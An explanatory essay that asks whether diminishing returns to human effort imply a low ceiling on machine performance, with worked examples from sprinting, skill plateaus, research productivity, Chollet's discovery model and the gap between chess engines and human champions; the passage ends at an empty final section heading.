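# Do diminishing returns to human effort cap how far machines can exceed us?

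## What are diminishing returns, and what is a ceiling?

Diminishing returns occur when each added unit of effort improves a result by less than the unit before it. This is common wherever people have worked at something for a long time, because early workers make the easy gains and later workers must put in more effort for smaller ones. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), some writers argue that if the best people in a field now work hard for tiny improvements, little remains to gain, so a machine that overtakes them cannot end up far ahead.

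Inferring a ceiling from diminishing returns confuses how hard the next improvement is with how much improvement remains possible. *Returns to effort* are the amount by which performance improves for each added unit of work, money or computation. They can be very low even when most of the possible improvement in a field remains. A sprint illustrates most of the terms needed to keep the two ideas separate.

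### One race, several limits

In 1912 the men's world record for 100 metres was 10.6 seconds. In 2009 Usain Bolt ran the distance in 9.58. Almost a century of better coaching, better tracks and many more runners had cut the record by about one second. A drag racer in the fastest class, a car built only for short straight-line races, covers 100 metres from a standing start in little more than two seconds.

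Suppose the task is to move a living person over 100 metres of ground, from rest, as fast as possible. The *ceiling* is the best performance that any method could reach, given the task's rules and the information available. Here, the rules require the passenger to survive. If a body can bear at most ten times the force of gravity, even for a moment, the ceiling is about 1.4 seconds, the time it takes to cover the distance at that steady acceleration. *Headroom* is the difference between the best human performance and the ceiling, here a little over 8 seconds. The *human–machine gap* is the difference between the best human performance and the best machine performance so far, here about 7.5 seconds. The gap can never exceed the headroom, but it can stay far below it until someone builds a good machine.

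A *method limit* is the best result that one particular approach can reach. Nobody knows the exact limit for running 100 metres, but no one will run it in two seconds. The *practical limit* is the best performance reachable with the time, money and computation available. For someone with a family car and an empty road, it is perhaps seven seconds, which is not much better than Bolt's time.

Sprinters' shrinking gains were decent evidence about the method limit of running but no evidence about the ceiling, because an engine does not share the limits of muscle. If the rules required competitors to use their own legs, the ceiling would fall to the limit of running, and the headroom might be a few tenths of a second. A claim about headroom therefore means little until we state the task.

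The spread among people doesn't show how far machines could exceed us either. *The range of human intelligence*, an overview by the research group AI Impacts, reports that the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. It explicitly leaves open how far above the human level performance can go, and rightly, since nobody could have worked out the drag racer's time from the difference between Bolt and a casual jogger.

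For most tasks nobody can calculate the ceiling. Tetris is an exception. In *The Essence of Interaction in Boundedly Complex, Dynamic Task Environments*, Gray, Lindstedt and colleagues trained programs on a version of the game that ends after 506 pieces. Each piece covers four squares and a row is ten squares wide, so 506 pieces can complete at most 202 rows. A program rewarded for completing rows came close to that limit, but its score levelled off at around 100,000 points. A program rewarded for points reached about 200,000, because the game gives 7.5 times as many points for clearing four rows at once as for clearing four rows singly.

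In prediction tasks, the ceiling is often below a perfect score. Even a very clever forecaster will be wrong half the time when predicting the toss of a fair coin. *Irreducible error* is the error that remains even for the best possible predictor, because the available information does not determine the outcome.

### Two curves that both flatten

Diminishing returns do not imply a ceiling. Suppose performance is given by either ln(1+*x*) or *x*/(1+*x*), where *x* is total effort and ln is the natural logarithm. Both formulas start at zero and at first rise at the same rate, and in both, each added unit of effort yields less than the last. But the logarithm grows without bound, while *x*/(1+*x*) never passes 1. The last column of the table uses a similar formula, 2*x*/(2+*x*), whose ceiling is 2.

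| Effort *x* | ln(1+*x*), no ceiling | *x*/(1+*x*), ceiling 1 | 2*x*/(2+*x*), ceiling 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.91 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 0.99 | 1.96 |

The columns are similar at first. An observer with records only up to *x* = 1, and the usual noise in the measurements, would struggle to tell the logarithm from the curve with a ceiling of 2, because the two differ by less than 4 per cent over that range. By *x* = 100 the logarithm is more than twice as high as the other curve. The observer could tell from the early data that returns are diminishing, but not which curve they follow, and the headroom depends entirely on the curve.

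The curves differ in how fast returns fall. At *x* = 100, one more unit of effort adds about a hundredth of a point on the logarithm, but only about a ten-thousandth on *x*/(1+*x*). A long, precise record can sometimes reveal the difference, provided the same rule continues to hold.

Growth without bound can still require enormous effort. Raising the logarithm to 10 takes about 22,000 units of effort, and raising it to 20 takes about 485 million. Someone with a fixed amount of effort to spend will therefore reach a practical limit, even though the task has no ceiling.

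A task can also have a ceiling without diminishing returns. In a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle, the ceiling is 1,000 pieces in place, but the last hundred go in faster than the first hundred because fewer candidates remain for each hole. Returns to effort improve until the puzzle is finished.

### Plateaus and true limits

So far each curve has described one method under one rule. Real learners change methods, and research on skill has a long record of people who mistook the limit of one method for the limit of what a learner could achieve. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who studied inherited ability, made this inference in 1869. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993) recount in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* that Galton observed that a person's daily gains from physical training shrink until they vanish, and concluded that the person's maximum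 is then "a rigidly determinate quantity".

Early evidence against Galton came from studies of telegraph operators. In the 1890s the psychologists William Bryan and Noble Harter followed operators who were learning Morse code and found long *plateaus*, which are periods in which measured performance barely improves, whatever the cause. With continued effort, many operators reorganised the skill and began improving again. In Bryan and Harter's account, learners went from listening for letters to hearing whole words. Even operators with long experience improved dramatically once a promotion depended on it. In 1958 the psychologist Fred Keller showed that better training could avoid the plateaus in receiving Morse code altogether, so they were not a fixed feature of the human ear or brain.

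Ericsson and colleagues collect similar cases from other trades. The winning speed at the world typing championship rose from 82 words a minute in 1904 to 147 in 1923, though better typewriters probably account for some of that rise. Typesetters with about ten years in the job raised their output by between 58 and 97 per cent over 20 weeks when their employer introduced a bonus. A gain over so few months is hard to attribute to equipment, so the typesetters had still been working far below what they could do after ten years of daily practice.

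In 1913 the psychologist Edward Thorndike called such levels "spurious limits". Building on this phrase, Gray and colleagues keep the word *plateau* for a level that a new method can surpass, and use *asymptote* for a limit in the mechanism that does the work. Their model case is the high jump. In the 1960s world records were rising by tiny steps, and the event seemed close to the limit of the human body. Then in 1968 Dick Fosbury went over the bar backwards, and the technique now named after him showed that jumpers had been at the limit of their older styles.

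Fosbury's winning jump in 1968, 2.24 metres, was an Olympic record but four centimetres short of the world record, so Gray and colleagues are wrong to write that he smashed world records. Progress was also slower than they suggest, since a jumper using the older straddle style still set a world record in 1978. But jumpers using the flop have since raised the record to 2.45 metres, so their main point holds. A plateau and an asymptote both look like a flat line on a chart, so, as they also note, the difference is often clear only in hindsight.

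Individual learning records can help show when someone tries a new method. *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (Gray and Lindstedt, 2017) reanalysed two classic studies of skilled performers and argued that performance dips while a person tries out a new method, then leaps above the old trend if the method works. *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries* (Destefano and Gray, 2016) looked for this pattern in nine students who each played 248 five-minute rounds of Space Fortress, a demanding shooting game that psychologists use to study learning. The players' average score followed the textbook curve, rising smoothly with ever smaller gains, but no individual player's scores did.

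One player's total score stayed flat from the 15th to the 18th hour of play, fell in the 19th and jumped in the 20th. In the 19th hour the player steered worse and missed more shots, yet destroyed as many targets as before. Destefano and Gray infer that the player was practising a new flight path, which allowed the player to weaken the central fortress, wait for a mine to appear, then shoot the mine and finish off the fortress within a second. The same player had earlier tried destroying the fortress so quickly that mines never appeared, but lost about a fifth of the usual score in one round and dropped the idea at once. Another player, after 25 hours, found a refinement that the game's programmers did not know was possible. Anyone studying two players this closely can mistake noise for a pattern. The comparison of average with individual curves is stronger evidence that a smooth curve of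 diminishing returns can be the sum of many separate stalls and jumps, which is a reason for caution when extrapolating a whole field's progress.

Even an asymptote in Gray's sense need not be a ceiling. It is the limit of what the human mechanism can do by any technique, and Gray and colleagues note that a better tool raises it. A machine replaces the mechanism. If high jumpers one day reach the limit of human legs and tendons, we still won't know how high a mechanical leg can jump.

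### Measuring the returns to research

Whole research fields show the same flattening as individual learners, and economists have measured it. The best-known attempt is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Like many economic models, it treats a technology's growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Research productivity is then the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. The paper estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that a rise in pay isn't counted as a rise in effort.

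Suppose 100 researchers improve a technology by 5 per cent a year, and decades later it takes 1,000 researchers to improve it at the same rate. Research productivity has then fallen to a tenth of its old value. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. In their standard example, keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

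Later reviewers have mostly accepted the pattern. An OECD essay on the debate that followed finds considerable agreement that a constant amount of research does not produce constant percentage gains in computer chips or American corn yields. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* considers the original study alongside further evidence and reaches much the same conclusion.

These findings measure returns to effort, and the method behind them cannot find a ceiling, because it compares this year's growth with this year's effort and has no term for the best possible chip or harvest. In the invented example, the technology keeps compounding at 5 per cent throughout. Chip density also kept doubling during the decades in which each researcher's contribution to the doubling collapsed, so falling productivity in 1990 was not a sign that chips were nearly as good as they could be.

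Whether returns diminish also depends on whether we measure progress in percentages or in units. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on a draft of the study, grants that progress gets harder in the specification the economists adopted, but asks why that should be the benchmark. Suppose the technology in the example stands at 100 units when 100 researchers work on it, and at 10,000 when 1,000 do. Growth of 5 per cent is then 5 units in the first year and 500 in the second. Output per researcher rises tenfold in units, from 0.05 to 0.5, even though returns diminish in percentages. Economists have a good reason to prefer percentages, since living standards grow in percentages, but that reason comes from the question they are studying rather than from the technology.

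### How far ahead depends on the scale

Chess has the most familiar scale of skill, and the same ambiguity runs through it. An *Elo rating* measures playing strength in such a way that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. A win counts one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, then A's expected score per game is

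*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

For a player 200 points ahead the exponent is −0.5. Ten to that power is 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is 0.76.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 |

The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 1,000 to everyone's rating wouldn't change any of its predictions, so it makes no sense to call a player rated 2800 "twice as good" as one rated 1400.

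*Singularity Skepticism 3*, a January 2018 blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an alternative scale called ExpElo, which replaces each Elo rating *R* with its exponential, *Q* = 10<sup>*R*/400</sup>. Player A's expected score against player B is then *Q*<sub>A</sub>/(*Q*<sub>A</sub> + *Q*<sub>B</sub>), which depends on the ratio of the two numbers and gives exactly the same predictions as Elo. Felten puts the historical pace of chess programs at about 50 Elo points a year, which is a straight line on the Elo scale but compound growth of 33 per cent a year on the exponential one. A lead of 800 Elo points becomes a hundredfold lead. For any measure, exponentiating turns a linear trend into an exponential one, and taking the logarithm turns an exponential trend into a linear one.

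Felten argues that Elo is nonetheless the natural scale for chess, because the game's officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and the United States Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. That is a sound reason to use Elo as a convention, but it doesn't show that each class is an equal step in skill. When a reader objected that players can only be ranked, and that any numbers attached to the ranking are arbitrary, Felten allowed that this was arguably correct for chess and pointed to image recognition, where the share of pictures a system gets wrong is a clear natural measure.

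Whether returns appear to diminish can depend on the measure chosen. A system that goes from 90 per cent correct to 99 and then to 99.9 gains 9 percentage points and then 0.9, which looks like sharply diminishing returns. But its error rate falls tenfold each time. Later gains in accuracy look small because the score can't exceed 100 per cent.

Rescaling doesn't change the order of players, so a flawless player stays at the top on any scale. Felten argues that perfect chess has a definite Elo rating. If a player chooses a worse move than necessary once in 100 moves, and games last 50 moves a side, roughly half her games contain no error. In those games she does as well as a perfect opponent. Even if she loses all the others, she scores at least 25 per cent, which puts her no more than 200 points below a perfect player.

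Alice's argument works because imperfect players sometimes play a perfect game. If performers approach the best score but never reach it, a change of scale can move that score to infinity, as the two curves from the table show. Suppose a system answers a share *x*/(1+*x*) of questions correctly after effort *x*. The share it gets wrong is 1/(1+*x*), and the logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed, is ln(1+*x*). The same results approach a ceiling of 1 if we plot the share of correct answers, but rise without limit if we plot the sign-reversed logarithm of the share of errors. Which plot better shows the room left for improvement depends on what the answers are used for. If they are medical diagnoses, cutting errors from one in 100 to one in 1,000 spares nine out of every ten patients the system would have misdiagnosed, even though the share of correct answers rises by less than one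 percentage point.

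## Does slowing human progress imply a low ceiling?

Few writers spell out the argument that leads from slow human progress to a low ceiling. In full it goes like this:

1. In many fields, each further gain costs people more effort than the last.
2. Gains have become this expensive because little improvement remains, so the best people are already close to the ceiling.
3. No method can pass the ceiling.
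4. Therefore machines cannot end up far ahead of the best people.

There is strong evidence that returns to human effort are falling, but this implies a low ceiling only if progress is slowing because few gains are left. Progress can also slow because people have exhausted one method, or because newcomers must study for longer before they can contribute. Neither problem would hold back a machine that works differently.

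### Pace or limit?

Writers have come closest to this argument when disputing the *singularity*, the idea that a machine able to improve its own design would soon leave human intelligence far behind. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted a singularity in about 2045. In reply, sceptics wrote mostly about how fast machines will improve and only a little about how far they can go.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). Wladawsky-Berger (2015), a technology blogger who largely sides with them, quotes the article at length. Allen and Greaves argued that research into natural systems such as the brain meets a *complexity brake*. As scientists learn more about such a system, they need more specialised knowledge to take the next step and have to revise their earlier beliefs more often. Allen and Greaves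 believed that the singularity would require either a thorough understanding of the brain or new theories of intelligence, and that the brake would slow progress towards both.

The complexity brake is a claim about returns to effort. Allen and Greaves expected the growth in complexity to end eventually, since the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys physical laws. Their forecast was about timing, and they wrote that at the end of the century "we will still be wondering if the singularity is near". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks down the article's argument premise by premise, and each conclusion is about what will not happen by 2045. AI Impacts also finds the argument weakly supported, because knowing that progress is slow and the distance is long doesn't tell us whether research will get there by a particular date.

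Slowing progress in brain science has mattered less than Allen and Greaves expected, because the builders of today's AI systems didn't wait for neuroscience. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent success of AI to training ever larger models on more data with more computation. Slow progress on one route to AI was therefore a poor guide to progress on another.

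In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years and denied only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. One of his reasons was that AI systems have tended to improve easily at first and then with great difficulty. He noted that learning algorithms often stop improving on a task however much they are tuned, which is a limit of the method.

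Walsh gives one hypothetical example of a bound. If each generation of a self-improving system adds only half as much intelligence as the generation before, the system never more than doubles its intelligence, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 2. But this bound comes from the fixed ratio. If the generations add 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, the total grows without limit, like the logarithm described earlier. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to any limit, and little reason to think that the limit must lie far beyond us.

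François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras neural-network software, came closest to concluding that slowing human progress implies a low ceiling in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, "would likely not develop greater capabilities than a smart contemporary human". That puts the limit close to the human level, but Chollet based the claim on the dependence of any mind on its surroundings, and on the observation that people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve proportionally exceptional things. He cited diminishing returns separately, as one reason why self-improving systems progress in a straight line or along an S-shaped curve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes and answers the essay passage by passage in MIRI's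 *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Others make narrower claims. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, argues that the difficulty of designing a mind rises faster than the mind's intelligence, which is also a claim about diminishing returns. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do claim that people are near the limit, but only at particular tasks such as forecasting.

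### A pool of 100 discoveries

In *The Singularity is not coming*, written five years before the essay that Yudkowsky answered, Chollet (2012) tried to explain slowing progress with a model. The number of scientists grew about tenfold in 50 years during the twentieth century, and by 2012 computers were perhaps a million times faster than in 1960. Yet Chollet judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He concluded that important discoveries within a field become exponentially harder to make, which cancels out the growth in resources.

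Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who agreed with parts of the 2017 essay, disputes that starting point. He holds that scientific progress has been accelerating, because each advance supplies tools for the next. Chollet based his claim of a slowdown on a general impression of how much physicists had come to understand, and later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen for data. But even if he is right about the slowdown, under his model it isn't a sign that a ceiling is near.

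In Chollet's model, a new field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has an impact and a required effort, both drawn at random between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and each picks the remaining discoveries that together yield the most impact within that limit. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher gains 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

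The first researcher does so well because a few discoveries happen to be both important and easy. Each takes roughly 8 points of effort, so the available effort is enough for about a dozen of them. The second researcher can choose only from the discoveries that remain.

The average discovery has an impact of 50, so the whole field contains about 5,000 points of impact. The first three researchers claim 1,357 of them. By then output per researcher has fallen by 69 per cent, but about 73 per cent of the impact is still unclaimed. The discoveries together require about 5,000 points of effort, so making them all would take the effort budgets of at least 50 researchers. It would therefore be badly wrong to conclude from the first three careers that the field was nearly exhausted.

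Now suppose the fourth researcher is a machine with 1,000 points of effort. It would gain about 1,500 points of impact, more than the first three researchers together, while a human in its place would gain a little over 200. The machine would face diminishing returns too, but it could make many discoveries that no human researcher could combine in one career.

The size of the pool hardly affects how steeply output falls. Researchers do best by taking the discoveries with the highest ratio of impact to effort. Suppose they have taken every discovery above some threshold ratio. While the threshold stays above 1, halving it doubles the total impact they have collected and quadruples the total effort they have spent, so total impact grows with the square root of total effort. The first *n* researchers together collect about 82√(*Nn*), where *N* is the number of discoveries, provided *n* is less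 than a sixth of *N*. The last two rows of the table use this formula and allow fractional values for the effort a discovery takes.

| Discoveries in the field | First researcher | Second | Third | Impact still unclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Chollet's runs) | 801 | 310 | 246 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 8,200 | 3,400 | 2,600 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 82,000 | 34,000 | 26,000 | 99.7% |

In every row the third researcher gains a little under a third of what the first did. Someone who knew only how fast output was falling could not tell whether 73 per cent of the field remained or 99.7 per cent. Chollet notes that the number of discoveries, as long as it is finite, changes only the scale of his graph, and that with an infinite supply progress would be proportional to effort. So the model has a ceiling because Chollet assumed a finite pool, and we can't tell from the falling curve where that ceiling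 is.

The curve isn't exponential either, though Chollet calls it that. In an exponential decline, each researcher would gain the same percentage of what the previous one gained. Here the second gains 39 per cent as much as the first, and the third 79 per cent as much as the second. The difference matters because Chollet then imagines an AI that researches AI and rewrites itself with each discovery. He assumes that each discovery speeds up the search for the next, but that the impact shrinks by a constant factor each time. Total knowledge then levels off, as in Walsh's halving example, and progress falls towards zero.

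With the square-root returns in Chollet's own simulation, an AI whose research speed rises in proportion to its knowledge instead gains knowledge at a steady rate until easy, important discoveries run short. Chollet allows that, even under his assumptions, progress could look exponential for a while if enough big discoveries were available. Nothing in his model implies that human researchers are near the end of that period.

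Chollet also saw that real fields don't have a fixed stock of discoveries. The invention of the transistor, for example, created a new field of things to do with transistors. He grants that such paradigm shifts would invalidate the simple model, and responds by applying the model to the shifts themselves. He argues that the pool of possible paradigm shifts is finite, that the most valuable ones come early, and that exponentially growing resources produce only a linear expansion in what scientists can discover. But he again assumes that the pool is finite and doesn't estimate its size. His reply also fits poorly with a low ceiling, because a stock of discoveries that keeps expanding at a steady rate will eventually pass any fixed level.

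Chollet chose random draws because he had no data, and he told readers to treat the model as something they had read on a random blog. The model is still useful because it shows how sharply returns can fall at the very start of a field.

### People as a measure of what is possible

Yudkowsky's reply mainly disputes using human performance to set limits on machines. In the MIRI text, he condenses part of Chollet's reasoning into the general rule that if human civilisation has put great effort into a problem and reached a certain level, no single agent can get much further on its own. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was already a counterexample. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, became another within three days of training. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who thinks the rule still holds for designing AI has to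 explain what makes that case special.

He answers the point about people with very high IQs similarly. All human brains share one design and have much the same size and speed, so we can learn little about other designs from the best of them. No chimpanzee, however clever, has built a rocket, but that was no evidence that humans couldn't.

Yudkowsky agrees that recent science has progressed at a roughly linear pace, but he blames the way people organise it. To illustrate how badly human effort adds up, he cites a chess game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who were led by four chess masters and discussed their moves in an online forum. Small gains from adding more people may therefore reflect poor coordination, and there may still be plenty of better moves to find.

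Two games are enough to refute a general rule, but they don't show how much room for improvement remains in medicine or engineering, where practice is slower and success is harder to judge. A Go program can easily play millions of games against itself, but a surgeon can't practise that way. Yudkowsky may be right that there is no sharp line between learning Go and learning to reason well in general, but the games alone don't establish it.

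He accepts that limits exist, writing that even the smartest mind couldn't expand faster than light and would eventually run out of atoms. He objects to a fallacy he calls "bounded, therefore harmless." A supernova's heat is finite, but a fireproof suit won't protect someone standing next to it. He also allows that physicists may be running out of basic laws to discover. Today's technology could still be far from the best those laws permit, just as a beginner can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still play terribly.

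### Would machines level off near us?

Genewein and colleagues also accept that there are hard limits, but they think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems as well as single ones. Their main reason is that computers can grow in ways that brains can't. More computation lets a system read and think faster and hold more in its working memory. Its operators can also copy it exactly, along with everything it has learned, whereas each new human researcher has to learn everything from scratch.

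Falling returns to human effort would be less of an obstacle if AI systems could do the research. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company could then match, within hours or weeks, the 18-fold rise in chip researchers that Bloom and colleagues measured, though any physical experiments would still take time.

Some hard limits apply to every machine, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, the imprecision of all measurement and the existence of problems that no computer can solve. But these limits rarely settle what is possible in a particular field. No computer could search every possible game of chess, for example, yet programs play extremely well. Walsh rightly points out that for some problems even good approximations are out of reach. But anyone who uses that as a ceiling has to prove it for the problem in question.

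The most direct case in *From AGI to ASI* for a plateau near the human level is the *abstraction barrier*, which doesn't depend on diminishing returns. Today's systems learn mainly from what people have written, so they may be unable to form concepts that people don't already have. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. To get further, a system might have to form new concepts from raw observations and test them with physical experiments, which would limit its pace.

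If the barrier exists, it is a limit of one training method, learning from human writing, and another method might remove it. Even if single systems did stall at about the human level, the authors expect that millions of copies working together could achieve far more. That is plausible for work that divides easily, such as screening a million molecules, but less obvious for a problem that needs one new idea. The authors leave open which kinds of task would benefit. They also work for a company that is trying to build such systems. Their judgement that a plateau is unlikely deserves some weight, but it is not a measurement of how far machines could exceed us in any field.

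### When the inference works

Slowing human progress implies a small machine lead if the machine has to use the same methods under the same constraints. In Chollet's model, a machine that arrives fourth with the usual 100 points of effort gains about as much as a fourth human would. In real research, a trial that measures how many patients survive for five years after a treatment takes at least five years, whether a human or a machine designs it.

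The conclusion also holds if independent evidence shows that little error remains. In noughts and crosses, perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, so no machine can do better than draw against a careful adult. We know this from a complete analysis of the game, not from the fact that most people stop improving at it in childhood.

Without such knowledge, slowing progress is weak evidence for a low ceiling, because it is so common. Suppose returns fall in every field with little room left to improve, and in 95 per cent of fields with plenty of room. Observing falling returns then multiplies the odds that a field has little room left by 1/0.95, an increase of about 5 per cent. The real share of fields with plenty of room that show falling returns is unknown, but Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in every industry they examined, and it would be odd if all of those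 industries had little room left.

### Four questions for each field

How often the inference fails in practice is a matter of history. For any field in which machines have caught up with people or overtaken them, we can ask:

1. How were returns to human effort falling?
2. What ceiling did people forecast, or what ceiling would the inference have suggested?
3. What level have machines reached?
4. What independent bound exists on the best possible performance?

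Dated forecasts and later reconstructions are different kinds of evidence. Allen and Greaves published their prediction in 2011, so we can check it against what happened, but it concerned timing. Forecasts of a ceiling are rarer. Where nobody made one, we can still work out what someone using the inference would have predicted from the human record. If that prediction fails, it counts against the inference, but not against people who never made it. Because we now know how far machines have got, a fair reconstruction uses only what people knew before machines overtook them.

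Famous machine successes can show that slowing human progress doesn't always imply a low ceiling. But they aren't a random sample of fields, so we can't use them to estimate how often that inference fails.

An independent bound on performance is valuable because a plateau in machine progress, like one in human progress, doesn't establish where the ceiling is. A machine's lead over humans shows that there was at least that much room for improvement. When machines stop improving, they may have reached the ceiling, or only the limit of the method their builders chose.

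## Did the slow gains of human chess players predict the strength of chess engines?

The best human players have improved slowly for half a century. Bobby Fischer reached an Elo rating of 2785 in July 1972. Garry Kasparov had raised the record by 66 points, to 2851, by 1999, and Magnus Carlsen had raised it by another 31, to 2882, by May 2014. No one has broken that record in the 12 years since. Carlsen still led the world list in May 2026, with a lower rating of 2840, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026).

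Meanwhile, the effort behind the record grew greatly. The first rating list published by FIDE, the international chess federation, contained 555 players, and the July 2026 list contained about 560,000. Part of that growth came from FIDE lowering the minimum rating for inclusion. Players today also train with computers far stronger than any human teacher. In *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, the psychologist Howard (2026) suggests that the best humans may be near their limit.

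### Did the players really improve?

A rating depends only on results against other rated players, so top ratings could rise without anyone playing better. In the early 1970s only Fischer and Anatoly Karpov passed 2700, whereas 35 players were above it in July 2026. Either many more players are now that strong, or ratings have inflated.

In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan checks this by rating players on their moves instead of their results. A chess program, or *engine*, first evaluates the reasonable moves in each position. Regan leaves out the first eight turns of every game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead. A statistical model then fits two numbers to the player's choices, one for how well the player notices small differences in value and one for how reliably the player avoids bad moves. The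 model uses these numbers to predict the player's average error on a fixed set of positions from world championship play, so players from different eras take roughly the same test. A formula converts the error into an Elo rating.

The results show no clear rating inflation. Players with Elo ratings of about 2600 in the late 1970s played at a level of 2647, and players with the same rating in 2006–2009 played at 2611, a difference within the margin of error. The combined level of play in world championship matches from 1972 to 2010 was 2735, one point above the players' Elo ratings. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) likewise found little or no inflation. More recently, ratings may have been deflating instead. A report for FIDE by the statistician Jeff Sonas found deflation even among masters and grandmasters, so the flat record since 2014 could hide a small real improvement.

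Move quality also gives a longer history than ratings do. Estimated from their moves, the players in the 1886 title match played at a rating of 2338. Alexander Alekhine and José Raúl Capablanca played at 2770 in their 1927 match, slightly above the combined figure for 1972 to 2010. Estimates from single matches are noisy, and those for the 1930s are much lower. Still, the best human play had reached the 2700s almost a century ago.

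### What would the human record have predicted?

By 2005, a forecaster would have known Fischer's and Kasparov's peak ratings, but no engine was yet rated above the best human. The human record had risen by about 2.4 points a year between those two peaks. At that pace, it would have reached about 3100 in 2100.

A forecaster who expected diminishing returns would have predicted a lower figure. If each further 27-year period brings half the gain of the one before, the record rises by 33 points by 2026 and by another 16 or 17 by 2053, but never passes 2917. This is a reconstruction rather than a published forecast, and a different rate of decline would give a different limit. The prediction is accurate for human players, putting the record at 2884 in 2026, two points above the actual one.

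The same curve was already failing for machines in 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses. By July 2020 the top engine on the list was rated 3558, more than 600 points above the limit of the slowing curve and more than 400 above the straight line's value for 2100.

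AI Impacts estimates that chess engines took about 49 years to cross the human range, starting in 1957, when a program played at a beginner's rating of about 800. That rating comes from a chart whose sources AI Impacts couldn't trace. The end date also depends on what counts as surpassing the best humans. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one short match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) gives a rougher figure of four decades.

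Taken at face value, these ratings imply that engines gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020. Engines moved slowly through the human range, but they didn't slow down at the top of it, around Kasparov's rating.

### A ceiling at 3600?

In January 2018 Felten made a more careful forecast than the one above, because it was based on perfect play instead of human progress. It started from the earlier argument that a player who makes one mistake in every two games is at most about 200 points below perfect play. That estimate is cautious, because it assumes that only half the games are free of mistakes. If a player has an independent 1 per cent chance of a mistake on each of 50 moves, about 61 per cent of games are free of mistakes.

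Felten then took a rating of about 3600 for perfect play from Regan's research. Stockfish, the strongest engine on Felten's chart, was rated around 3400. AlphaZero, the self-taught program from Google's DeepMind, was perhaps at 3500 and would therefore score about 36 per cent against a perfect player. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, AlphaZero could earn that score only by drawing 72 per cent of the games, and in each of those it would have to avoid any mistake that turned a draw into a loss.

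In the preceding post on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten had shown that engine ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years. At the usual 50 points a year, they would reach the ceiling in a couple of years, so Felten concluded that chess performance was likely to "flatline within a few years".

The reasoning is sound if the figure of 3600 is right, but that figure is much less certain than the rest. Regan's formula is

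rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

and a player who makes no errors gets 3571. Regan fitted the line to six groups of players rated from 2200 to 2700, so perfect play lies almost 900 points beyond the data. A curve on which the average error falls by about 9 per cent for each 100 rating points fits the same six groups almost as well. On that curve the error never reaches zero, so it gives no rating for perfect play at all. The straight line later ran into trouble when Regan obtained data on players from 1000 to above 2800, as Regan told Krunic (2024), in *Interview with Ken Regan*.

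Regan's measure of error was also imperfect because it relied on Rybka 3, an engine from 2008, at a limited search depth. A player who always agreed with Rybka would show no errors and receive a rating of 3571, whatever Rybka's real strength. The method would penalize a stronger engine for finding a better move.

Regan had a second argument for a ceiling near 3600. If a player rated 2800, such as Vladimir Kramnik, can draw one game in fifty against any opponent, that player scores 1 per cent of the points, and the opponent's lead can't exceed about 800 rating points. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows how often Kramnik would draw against perfect play. One draw in 500 games would put the ceiling at 4000, and one in 5,000 would put it at 4400.

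### Why engine ratings are hard to read

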